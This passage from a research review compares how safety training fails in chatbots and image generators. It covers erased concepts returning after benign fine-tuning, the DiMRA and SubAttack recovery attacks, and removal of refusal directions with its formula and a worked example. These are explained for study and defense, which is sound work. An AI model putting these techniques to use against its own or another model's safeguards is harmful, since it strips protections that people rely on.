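| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Here the LoRA version of ESD stayed safer than the full-weight version after every kind of fine-tuning, so the first table does not show that LoRA erasure is generally more fragile. None of the three datasets made the unedited model, which serves as a control, produce more nudity, so training on these pictures weakened the erasure rather than teaching the erased models nudity.

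Nudity also came back before the model learned the new style. On one test prompt, the share of unsafe images rose steeply early in training, while the images came to resemble the Pokémon pictures only slowly. With all 848 Pokémon pictures, unsafe output kept climbing, and a model whose nudity had been erased with SDD reached about 70% unsafe images on one set of prompts. With very few pictures, safety dropped sooner but partly recovered as the model overfitted to them.

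Kim and colleagues saw something similar in FLUX.1, a newer generator whose developer has not disclosed how much safety training it had. When they asked for portraits signed by the artist, 3% had a signature before fine-tuning and 25% did after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures without signatures. Part of the increase could come from the model following prompts more literally.

### What the fine-tuned weights contain

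To find out what the fine-tuning had learned, Kim and colleagues examined the two LoRAs separately. After both stages, the weights are

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

where $W_0$ is the original model, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ the erasure and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ the Pokémon training. Subtracting an add-on from the original model should reverse its effect. When they subtracted the erasure, the model drew explicit images even for a mild prompt. When they subtracted the Pokémon training, the model drew less nudity, even for a prompt that asked for it. Pictures of cartoon animals have no obvious connection with nudity, so the Pokémon add-on seems to have picked up the opposite of the erasure.

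A simple way to write this is to split the fine-tuning into a style part and a part that cancels a fraction $a$ of the erasure:

$$\Delta W_{\text{ft}}\approx \Delta W_{\text{style}}-a\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

The fine-tuned model then keeps only a fraction $1-a$ of its erasure. Subtracting $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ from the original model adds $a\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, which is why nudity would fall. Adding $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ to the original model should make it less safe.

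An experiment with five photographs of a sneaker bears out this last prediction. Kim and colleagues trained two add-ons on the photographs, changing only whether they started from the erased model or the original, then attached each to the original model. With an explicit prompt, the add-on trained on the erased model gave 62% harmful images, and the other gave 32%. This is stronger evidence than the subtraction test, which they illustrate with sample images but no rates. The subtraction test led them to their defense, Modular LoRA, which detaches the erasure during fine-tuning. A direct check would be to measure how closely $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ lines up with $-\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$.

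### Erased concepts that return

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call the effect concept resurgence and tested seven erasure methods for it. Besides ESD, SDD and UCE, they tested MACE, which combines a calculated edit to cross-attention with LoRA training; SalUn and Scissorhands, which retrain the weights most closely tied to the concept; and EraseDiff, which treats erasing and preserving as two linked optimization problems.

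In one task, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds, then trained the model on pictures of unrelated things such as trout and roses. In a third, they erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, then trained the model on images from harmless prompts. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning.

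| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | Not usable |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
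| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Some of the stable results are weak evidence that erasure lasts, because the methods had erased little to begin with. The model treated with SalUn still drew the objects 83.1% of the time before fine-tuning, and UCE had barely reduced unsafe content. But UCE did erase the celebrities, and they stayed erased even though Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of that model's weights, whereas they used only a LoRA for most of the other methods.

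Very little training was enough to bring some concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, fine-tuning for 1,000 steps on 50 pictures brought them back in 16% of images, and 20 steps on 250 pictures brought them back in 12%. Using more pictures or more steps increased the effect. With ESD, but not the other six methods, erasing more concepts at once also made them more likely to return. For fewer than 1% of prompts, an erased object appeared when the prompt named something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane.

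UCE holds up well under fine-tuning, although in the partial-completion test it brought back the erased concept more often than any other method. Its model still contains the knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning rarely reconnects the concept's name to it. UCE redirects particular words to something more general, and fine-tuning on captions about other people does little to undo that. Suriyakumar and colleagues also think its stability comes from calculating the edit directly and confining it to cross-attention. A change can therefore be shallow, in that it leaves the ability in place, and still be durable.

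### Why unrelated data can be enough

*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned the effect into an attack called DiMRA. The attacker needs the model's weights but does not need to know which concept the developer erased. The attacker uses ordinary training on pictures that exclude the concept, ideally the same ones the developer used to preserve the model's other abilities, or generated pictures that resemble them. In one example, the attack restored Van Gogh's style after SalUn had erased it.

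Their explanation is that erasure by fine-tuning stops at an unstable point. Many methods combine two losses. One preserves ordinary images, which keeps the weights near their original values, and the other pushes the model away from the concept. The second loss never settles. If it rewards the model for predicting noise badly on pictures of the concept, the predictions can always get worse. If it trains the model to treat a Van Gogh as an ordinary painting, this is impossible in late denoising steps, when the style is already visible. Later training drops the second loss but still pulls the weights toward their original values.

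A sketch with a single weight shows how fast this could work. Suppose the original value is $\theta_p$, ordinary training pulls the weight back in proportion to its distance from $\theta_p$, with strength $k$, and erasure pushes it away with a constant force $u$. The two balance at a distance of $u/k$. Without the push, $n$ training steps of size $\eta$ leave a distance of

$$\theta_n-\theta_p=(1-\eta k)^n\,\frac{u}{k}$$

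With $\eta k=0.05$, 36% of the erasure is left after 20 steps and 10% after 45. The new pictures can undo the erasure without showing the erased concept, as long as training on them shifts the weights that the erasure changed back toward their earlier values. The erasure remains in any weights that this training doesn't shift back.

This account fits some methods better than others. ESD has no loss that preserves ordinary images, although its small number of updates also keeps the weights near the original. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues exclude methods such as UCE, which calculate an edit instead of training toward one. These methods held up best in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) tried a range of techniques for recalling erased concepts and drew a broader conclusion, that existing methods do not remove the information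 at all. Gradient ascent's low rates in the partial-completion test are some evidence against a claim that strong.

### SPQR and work from 2026

The SPQR benchmark, which Alam and colleagues released in November 2025 and have since revised, compares 11 erasure methods under three kinds of benign fine-tuning: training all of the denoiser's weights for 10 to 20 passes through the data, training only the cross-attention layers for 3 to 8 passes, and training a LoRA for 1 to 3. The general dataset contains about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Other datasets have captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, or consist of art or medical scans.

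Safety, prompt-following, image quality and robustness each get a score, and the SPQR score is their harmonic mean. Robustness depends on $\Delta_h$, the change in the percentage of harmful images after fine-tuning:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

A model that does not change scores 0.5, and only a model that becomes safer can score higher. Solving for $\Delta_h$ gives $\ln\frac{1-R}{R}$, which the table shows in parentheses, in percentage points. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts, and Forget-Me-Not reduces attention from the image to the concept's name.

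| Method | All weights | Cross-attention only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 (−3.9) | 0.942 (−2.8) | 0.980 (−3.9) |
| UCE | 0.942 (−2.8) | 0.786 (−1.3) | 0.819 (−1.5) |
| ESD | 0.684 (−0.8) | 0.657 (−0.6) | 0.950 (−2.9) |
| STEREO | 0.383 (+0.5) | 0.549 (−0.2) | 0.923 (−2.5) |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 (+1.7) | 0.120 (+2.0) | 0.087 (+2.4) |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 (+1.7) | 0.113 (+2.1) | 0.146 (+1.8) |

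By Alam and colleagues' own formula, the worst score in this table corresponds to a rise of 2.4 points, and the worst in the whole benchmark, for AdvUnlearn on adversarial prompts, to a rise of about 4.5. They describe the low scores as a severe collapse, but changes this small are hard to distinguish from detector error and are far smaller than those Suriyakumar and colleagues measured. Alam and colleagues also report that repeating the erasure after fine-tuning recovers 81% of ESD's original safety, which is hard to reconcile with their formula, because ESD's score implies that it had not lost any.

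The ranking of the methods is more useful than the size of their scores, and Alam and colleagues recommend reading the overall SPQR score that way. RECE ranks first in the general test with 0.956, followed by UCE with 0.940, while AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not are near the bottom with 0.411 and 0.392. A model with no change in safety and perfect scores on everything else would get only 0.8. UCE's high rank agrees with the earlier results, and RECE builds on UCE. Captions in other languages weakened most methods more than photographs with English captions did, and ESD's robustness fell to 0.291. ESD's robustness was between 0.300 and 0.321 on the newer generators SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, so the weakness is not limited to older models.

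LoRA fine-tuning was the mildest of the three for most methods, which seems to contradict the jump from 3.90% to 20.02% that Kim and colleagues reported. But the LoRA runs were much shorter. One to three passes over 5,000 pictures in batches of 16 take roughly 310 to 940 steps, compared with 3,100 to 6,250 for full training. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first 500 steps, so the shortest LoRA runs would have ended before it reached its full value. A larger LoRA did more damage, with ESD's robustness falling from 0.981 at rank 4 to 0.867 at rank 16.

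A smaller study from April 2026, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tracks when an erased concept returns. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which a concept had been erased. They did this in ten stages, from 50 pictures up to 500, starting with concepts close to the erased one and moving further away. They counted a concept as revived when a classifier recognized it in at least 30% of images and the images matched the prompt nearly as well as the original model's. The erasure method Receler uses small added modules trained against adversarial prompts.

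| Method | Van Gogh's style | Golf ball |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-U | Revived at stage 6 | Revived at stage 1 |
| ESD-X | Not revived | Revived at stage 4 |
| UCE | Not revived | Never properly erased |
| Receler | Not revived | Not revived |

With ESD-U, the golf ball came back after training on only 50 pictures. Aladawi and colleagues argue that an object is stored more compactly than a style, so fewer weights must change to restore it. One object and one style are too few to establish that. But ESD-X outlasted ESD-U, and UCE was also durable, so in all these cases erasure confined to cross-attention lasted longer under benign training. Models erased with ESD-X and UCE nevertheless did worst when continuing a half-finished image.

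### Text and images side by side

Fine-tuning damages safety early in both language models and image generators. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on benign data, most of the damage came in the first ten steps, or 640 examples. Kim and colleagues trained an image generator in batches of four and sampled from it every 200 steps, or 800 training images. They saw nudity return before the cartoon style appeared. The scale is similar, although steps and examples are not strictly comparable between the two kinds of model.

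It is less clear whether the early damage has the same cause in text and images. In text, a gradual start prevented most of it. In images, Kim and colleagues found that lower learning rates slowed the return of nudity, and SPQR's gradual start may be one reason its changes were so small. Neither result isolates the effect of the first few steps, but repeating the Pokémon experiment with and without a gradual start would. If nudity still returned with a gradual start, only later, that would favor the steady pull that Yuan, Zhao and colleagues describe over an initial shock.

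The image experiments used benign data, so they are best compared with benign fine-tuning of Llama-2, which took it from 1.5% to as much as 25.5%, rather than with the highest text result, 87.9%, which came from harmful data. Nudity in the full-weight ESD model reached a level similar to Llama-2's after benign fine-tuning, rising from 11.5% to an average of 27.4% over the three cartoon datasets. Erased objects and celebrities came back far more completely, often in over 90% of images, but those concepts are harmless, and none of these studies made an equivalent measurement for a chatbot that has unlearned a person's name.

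Similarity between the new data and the erased content clearly matters for images. Danbooru's suggestive illustrations did more damage than *Naruto*, and *Naruto* generally did more than Pokémon. Visual resemblance may matter rather than shared category. Aladawi and colleagues tested a defense that shields the features of chosen neighboring concepts. Shielding pearls and eggs delayed the golf ball's return until stage 4, while shielding other sports balls delayed it only until stage 2. For text, Qi and colleagues' explanation suggests that form matters rather than subject, since database queries are unrelated to dangerous requests but start differently from the chat model's usual answers. Both kinds of similarity could matter for both images and text, and a text experiment that varied the topic while keeping the opening words fixed would help separate them.

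The image studies give strong evidence that fine-tuning restores an old ability, because the fine-tuning pictures did not contain the celebrities, objects or nudity that came back. Benign training of language models supports the same conclusion, since chat summaries cannot teach a model to answer dangerous requests. The evidence from harmful training is more mixed. A hundred examples cannot supply the knowledge behind answers on 11 kinds of harm, so that knowledge must come from pretraining. But the examples do teach a new habit of complying, which is how Llama-2 became more harmful than its pretrained version. The sneaker add-on also made an image generator more harmful than it was originally, but the extra harm came from an overcorrection against the erasure, not from the training photographs.

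## Refusal directions and concept directions

Fine-tuning removes refusals by changing a chatbot's weights, but a much smaller change, made while the model is running and without training, can also remove them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusals depend largely on one direction in a chat model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Removing the direction stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers have also found directions in image generators, but these mostly correspond to things in the picture.

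### Finding and removing the direction

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, set out the procedure. The model reads a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and the researcher records its activation $h$ at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins. If $\mu$ is the average activation for the harmful prompts and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

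$$r=\mu-\nu,\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

where $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Projection removes it:

$$h'=h-(\hat r^{\top}h)\,\hat r$$

The term in parentheses measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the subtraction sets this to zero. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from whichever layer worked best and removed it at every layer. One can cause refusals by adding a multiple of $\hat r$ instead.

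Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the harmful average is $(4,4)$ and the harmless average is $(1,0)$. Then $r=(3,4)$, its length is 5, and $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$.

| New prompt | Activation | Extent along $\hat r$ | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $(5,5)$ | 7.0 | $(0.8,-0.6)$ |
| Harmless | $(2,-1)$ | 0.4 | $(1.76,-1.32)$ |

The harmful prompt's activation moves by 7, while the harmless one's moves by only 0.4, so ordinary answers should change little. Adding $7\hat r$ to the harmless activation gives $(6.2,4.6)$, which has a component of 7.4 along the direction. A model that relied on this direction to refuse would then refuse the harmless prompt.

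The method detects only a difference between averages. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, illustrates this with two oval clouds of points that share a center, one horizontal and one vertical. The clouds are easy to tell apart, but the difference between their averages is zero.

The direction's meaning also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject as well as in how the model responds. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) cites evidence that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a direction computed from such prompts may mix the two. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not, which ties the direction more closely to behavior.

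### More than one direction

Piras and colleagues argue that a single average misses some of the structure of refusal. They train a self-organizing map, a grid of 16 points spread across the harmful activations, and subtract the harmless average from each point to get 16 candidate directions. They prove that a map with only one point is close to the average, so the older method is a special case. They then search for the set of two to seven directions that produces the most harmful answers when removed together. In tests that included Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models, removing several directions suppressed refusals more effectively than removing one, and also outperformed specialized jailbreak methods.

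This result shows that removing the average direction can leave some refusal behavior in place. It doesn't show how many dimensions refusal has, because the search optimizes directly for harmful answers and each extra projection removes more of the activation. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose earlier method Piras and colleagues use for comparison, found several directions at right angles to one another and removed them one at a time. If removing any one of them suppresses refusals, that is more direct evidence against a single refusal direction.

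*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its directions by averaging those of several features linked to refusal. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The paper compares the averaged directions with randomly chosen features and random directions, and switches the refusal features off to test whether the model still refuses without them. The single direction is effective at breaking refusals, but it is now better understood as an incomplete description of them.

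### Refusal in diffusion language models

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to LLaDA and two other diffusion language models. They computed each direction from up to 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then removed it at every layer, token and denoising step. The table gives results on 100 harmful instructions. They used a keyword list to detect refusals and the classifier Llama Guard 2 to assess whether answers were safe.

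| Model | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 97% → 0% | 99% → 16% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 98% → 7% | 100% → 19% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 26% → 16% | 50% → 31% |

An attack that optimizes an adversarial suffix, originally designed for autoregressive models, barely affected LLaDA, which still refused 96% of the time.

In LLaDA, every token can draw on the whole prompt, so even tokens before the user's request can contain information about it, unlike in an autoregressive model. A direction taken from the formatting tokens before the request worked nearly as well as one taken from those after it, leaving 4% of answers with a refusal phrase and 19% rated safe.

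Removing the direction only during the early denoising steps caused most of the damage, while removing it only in the last few steps had little effect. Earlier interventions also had more influence in the experiments that forced a phrase into LLaDA's answer. Removing the direction from the prompt's tokens accounted for most of the effect, and removing it only from the answer's tokens had a much weaker effect. LLaDA processes the prompt again at every step, so the early steps may matter because the model is still using its representation of the request to determine what kind of answer to write.

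A refusal direction found with English prompts also suppressed refusals to Chinese prompts, and the reverse, leaving refusal phrases in 1% and 3% of answers. When Shnaidman and colleagues copied LLaDA's direction into the autoregressive Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had no measurable effect. They conclude that these representations depend on the architecture. However, there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates, so a copied vector would probably fail between two autoregressive models as well. A fairer test would first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's.

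### Text directions applied to image inputs

Multimodal language models accept pictures but reply in text, and most of their safety training uses text alone. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed only from text would also work when the input was an image. They strengthened it with the formula

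$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\hat r^{\top}h)\,\hat r$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the removal formula, while a positive $\alpha$ amplifies whatever refusal signal is present. In Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5, amplifying the signal at most layers made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. But the models also refused safe images, and amplification at one layer of Gemma 3 made it refuse 96.4% of them.

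D'Incà and colleagues trace this to a component that all image activations share and that happens to point toward refusal. They estimate the component by averaging the model's activations on randomly colored images with no content, then subtract it. After the subtraction, only the activations for unsafe images aligned with refusal. Their method, MARS, steers the model only when the remaining signal points toward refusal. It raised Qwen3-VL's refusals by 59.4% in a test of video jailbreaks.

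A text direction therefore carries over to images, but imperfectly. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes how steering a model's text activations can overwhelm the image's influence, a related problem when the decision to refuse should depend on what the image shows.

### What an erased image generator still responds to

In image generators, the corresponding research looks for directions that represent the unwanted content itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, revised in October 2026, search for them in the token embeddings of Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, with which the text encoder begins. Their attack, SubAttack, builds a new vector as a mixture of the existing ones:

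$$v_{\text{att}}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight in the mixture. A small network sets the weights. It is trained with the ordinary noise-prediction loss on pictures of the erased concept, while the image generator stays frozen. The method then projects the learned vector out of every token embedding and searches again, so the next vector is at right angles to the first. SubAttack uses five such vectors and succeeds if any of them brings the concept back.

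For each concept, the table gives the share of 900 test cases in which a classifier found the concept, first with ordinary prompts and then with SubAttack. SPM is an erasure method that trains small add-on modules.

| Erasure method | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 18.8% → 97.6% | 5.8% → 81.0% | 9.3% → 91.3% |
| UCE | 23.0% → 81.7% | 71.4% → 98.3% | 6.6% → 82.7% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 90.0% → 100% | 21.6% → 96.3% | 51.6% → 97.8% |
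| SPM | 22.6% → 74.9% | 43.8% → 82.8% | 43.8% → 84.9% |

Some of these erasures, such as Forget-Me-Not's for nudity, barely worked even before the attack. The attack also gets five tries, which raises its success rate. If each try succeeded as often as an ordinary prompt, five independent tries on ESD would produce Van Gogh's style about 26% of the time and nudity about 65%. SubAttack's rates are well above both.

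Because each vector is a mixture of words, the words with the largest weights show which associations it uses. For a church, they include related words such as the Scottish "kirk". An ESD model drew garbage trucks for only 4% of ordinary prompts, but the attack still found "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For nudity, the original model relied mainly on explicit synonyms, while strongly erased models relied on indirect associations. The restriction to word mixtures did little to weaken the attack. CCE, an older method that can choose any vector, did slightly worse on all three concepts in the ESD model.

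Chen and colleagues conclude that an erased concept survives as a readable linear subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of the vectors they found. They add that this subspace may not be unique and may not contain everything the model has learned about the concept. ESD and UCE change the denoiser but not the text encoder, so the token embeddings are the same before and after erasure. The attack has therefore found combinations of words to which the erased denoiser still responds, and these are better described as inputs that the erasure missed than as traces of the concept in the embeddings.

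The training pictures could also have supplied information that the model no longer contained. The evidence is mostly against this, because the vectors found in erased models also worked in the original model in more than 80% of cases. Running the same search for an object the original model never learned would show how much the pictures contribute.

### Projecting the concept out

The defense, SubDefense, uses the same vectors. If $V$ is a matrix with one attack vector in each column, every token embedding becomes

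$$v_i'=v_i-V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}v_i$$

With a single column, this is the formula that removes a refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates for nudity in an ESD model, with 100 directions removed. UnlearnDiff optimizes the wording of each prompt. Chen and colleagues reran SubAttack and CCE from scratch against the defended model.

| Test | ESD | ESD with SubDefense |
|---|---|---|
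| Ordinary prompts | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiff | 51.1% | 4.6% |
| SubAttack | 97.6% | 42.3% |
| CCE | 85.1% | 75.7% |

Image quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 18.23 to 19.20. Removing more directions lowered CCE's success rate to 8.9%, but ordinary images degraded faster once more than 100 were removed.

SubDefense also made other erased models more resistant to SubAttack. It cut the attack's success rate for nudity from 81.7% to 28% on UCE and from 100% to 62.9% on Forget-Me-Not. On STEREO, which was already trained against adversarial prompts, SubDefense lowered the rate from 21.7% to 6.7% by removing only 20 directions.

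SubDefense's advantage over RECE, which also builds on UCE, depends heavily on the attack. Under SubAttack, the concept "church" returned in 5.2% of cases with SubDefense and 80.3% with RECE. But SubDefense removes the kind of direction that SubAttack searches for, so UnlearnDiff is the fairer test. Under UnlearnDiff, "church" returned in 39.8% of cases with SubDefense and 50.8% with RECE, and nudity returned in 73.6% and 76.4%, respectively.

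CCE supplies its own input vector, so SubDefense must project that vector too. Anyone who can skip this step or restore the original token table could presumably undo the protection, so the defense suits a hosted service better than a model with public weights.

Each token embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 dimensions, so removing 100 directions deletes 13% of them, and some attacks still succeed. In LLaDA, removing one direction out of 4,096 was enough to stop refusals. This difference is weak evidence of how widely each model spreads its information, because a defender has to block every way past the safety training and an attacker needs to find only one.

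### Steering image generators

Other methods add a direction while the image generator runs. A simple way to get one is to subtract the embeddings of two prompts, such as "a person" and "a person wearing clothes". Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, found that this changes nudity but also much else in the picture. They instead train a vector $d$, which is added to the prompt's embedding $c$, so that the model's noise prediction moves away from the unwanted concept:

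$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c+d,t)\;\leftarrow\;e_0-w\,(e_u-e_0)$$

Here $e_u$ is the prediction for the unwanted concept, $e_0$ is the prediction with no prompt, and $w$ is the strength. The right side has the same form as ESD's training target, but the change is stored in one vector and the model's weights do not change.

Recent generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use diffusion transformers, in which text and image tokens pass through the same attention layers. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) steered the text encoders of such generators with a direction from a separate language model. They computed the direction by averaging the difference in the language model's activations between 1,000 safe prompts and closely matched unsafe ones. To transfer it, they fitted a map between the language model's activations and the text encoder's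 on 27,000 harmless texts. The table gives the share of unsafe images generated from the I2P prompts, with a map that only rotates the activations.

| Generator | No steering | Random vector | Direction from its own encoder | Direction from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 8.7% |
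| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 0.2% |

The FLUX.1 results are the most convincing because a random vector had almost no effect on that model. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random vector removed over 40% of the unsafe images, so part of their improvement may come from any large enough disturbance. Z-Image-Turbo's rate of 0.2% also came with a rise in FID from 31.7 to 73.5, which suggests considerable damage to its ordinary images.

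Chrabąszcz and colleagues likewise found that adding a fixed direction often damages harmless pictures. Their method changes an activation only if it lies in a region typical of unsafe prompts. It uses a small network, rather than a fixed direction, to learn where unsafe activations should move. The method works on both Z-Image and Infinity, an autoregressive image generator.

### Where steering is reliable

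Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, compared three places to steer FLUX.1 Dev: the text encoder; the double-stream blocks in the middle of the network, where information from the text begins to shape the image; and the later single-stream blocks, which are closer to the finished image. At each place, they trained a sparse autoencoder on six categories of harmful prompts, then adapted it to a seventh, sexual content. The table gives the share of unsafe images and an FID score for how much the steering disturbed the images.

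| Steered part | Sexual prompts | All harmful prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 24.7% | – |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream blocks | 11.8% | 18.9% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream blocks | 14.7% | 24.4% | 11.9 |

Steering the late blocks disturbed the images most and hardly changed the overall rate. Steering the middle blocks gave the safest results and was the most stable under adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, though, it was only slightly better than steering the text encoder, which disturbed the images less.

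The full method, SafeDIG, predicts the best place and type of intervention before training. It lowered the overall share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 11.5% on FLUX.1 Dev and from 45.7% to 25.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Xue and colleagues did not separate the effects of individual denoising steps, so their result concerns depth in the network, not when during generation steering works best.

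*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Some heads respond much more strongly than others to a given concept, and suppressing a small number of them can change the generated image. The paper's defense detects risky words by the pattern of heads that respond to them, then reduces the attention those words receive. On a set of prompts for which the unmodified generator always produced sexual content, the defense lowered the rate of such content to 45.9% on FLUX and 38.0% on Qwen-Image.

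### Behavior and content

Removing a refusal direction makes a language model less safe because that direction controls whether the model uses an ability it still has. The same arithmetic makes an image generator safer when it removes a concept direction, which helps specify what the picture contains.

The same contrast appears when the directions are added, as more of the refusal direction makes a chatbot decline harmless requests, while more of a concept direction puts more of the concept in the picture. Poppi and colleagues saw this second effect in the video generator Wan2.2, using a vector that points from unsafe content toward safe content. When they subtracted three times the vector, about 75% of the videos were unsafe, compared with about 7% when they added five times the vector.

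Their FLUX.1 results also show that this kind of steering can work without a refusal mechanism in the generator. They steered T5-XXL, a text encoder that was never trained as a chatbot and does not refuse prompts. The vector most likely works by changing what the prompt describes.

The two kinds of experiment therefore aren't direct counterparts. The language-model equivalent of SubDefense would remove a chatbot's ability to produce certain dangerous content, even when it doesn't refuse. The image equivalent of removing a refusal direction would disable whatever the erasure added. Subtracting an erasure's LoRA comes close, because it made the model draw more explicit images, but it changes weights rather than activations. SubAttack instead leaves the erasure in place and finds inputs that the erasure doesn't cover.

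### The search for refusal in image generators

No published study appears to have found a refusal direction inside an image generator. Poppi and colleagues cite a method for video generators, *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2026), but they describe its directions as drawn from paired data, much like their own. The term "refusal vector" in the title does not mean that the vector controls behavior.

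Image generators may have little refusal behavior to find. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven of them with requests for pictures that would be useful for a harmful purpose, and they refused 2.45% on average.

Some image generators use a language model as their text encoder. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) explains that developers usually freeze this model and use it only to extract features from the prompt. It never writes an answer, so it cannot refuse in words. A chatbot's refusal direction could still be present in the encoder, but the denoiser is trained to turn the encoder's features into pictures, and nothing in that training requires a refusal signal to stop image generation.

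Unified models, which produce text and images with the same network, are a better place to look for refusal directions. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained one such model, Janus-Pro, to refuse requests for pictures of feet, which stood in for an unsafe concept. The paper reports that the trained models usually refused when the prompt contained the word "feet" and never refused safe concepts, but only one of them ever refused when the prompt used a rare expression for feet. The refusal is a text reply given in place of an image, so it may rely on the same kind of direction as a chatbot's refusal.

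In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) show that directions can carry over from text to images in models that generate both. They computed directions for concepts such as emotion, age and size from pairs of short sentences, then added them while the model generated image tokens. In the middle layers of UniAR, these text directions had 84% of the effect of directions computed from images. In two other models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, they often worked better than the image directions, mainly because those were weak. The directions for left and right barely transferred.

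The two kinds of activation still occupy separate regions in UniAR. Its average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to its average for sad images than to its average for happy sentences. The text and images did share part of the direction from sad to happy. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a safety intervention found in text should therefore carry over to images, but they tested only concepts that describe content, not refusal. Shnaidman and colleagues did find a refusal direction in MMaDA, which can also generate images, but they measured only the model's text answers.

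Some commercial image systems refuse often. When Xu and colleagues requested signs bearing hateful statements, GPT Image 2 returned an image 6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image 19%, Ideogram 4.5 53% and Seedream 5.0 Pro 97%. They could not tell whether the image model itself or a filter around it had blocked a request, so they studied refusal activations in an open-weight language model instead.

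Researchers could use Janus-Pro to test directly whether refusals of image requests depend on a refusal direction or a concept direction. They could compare its activations on image requests that it refuses and accepts, then remove the direction given by the average difference and see whether it draws the forbidden picture. They could also add that direction to its activations on requests for unrelated objects, such as a bicycle or a tree. If the model then refused those requests, the direction would control behavior, as it does in a chatbot. If only pictures of feet were affected, it would be another concept direction.

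## Whether one explanation covers text and images

Chatbots and image generators could lose their safety training in similar ways but for different reasons. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something about both kinds of model.

| Explanation | Prediction for language models | Prediction for image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Order of generation: training mostly changes what the model produces first | Safety fades over the tokens of an answer | Safety fades over the denoising steps |
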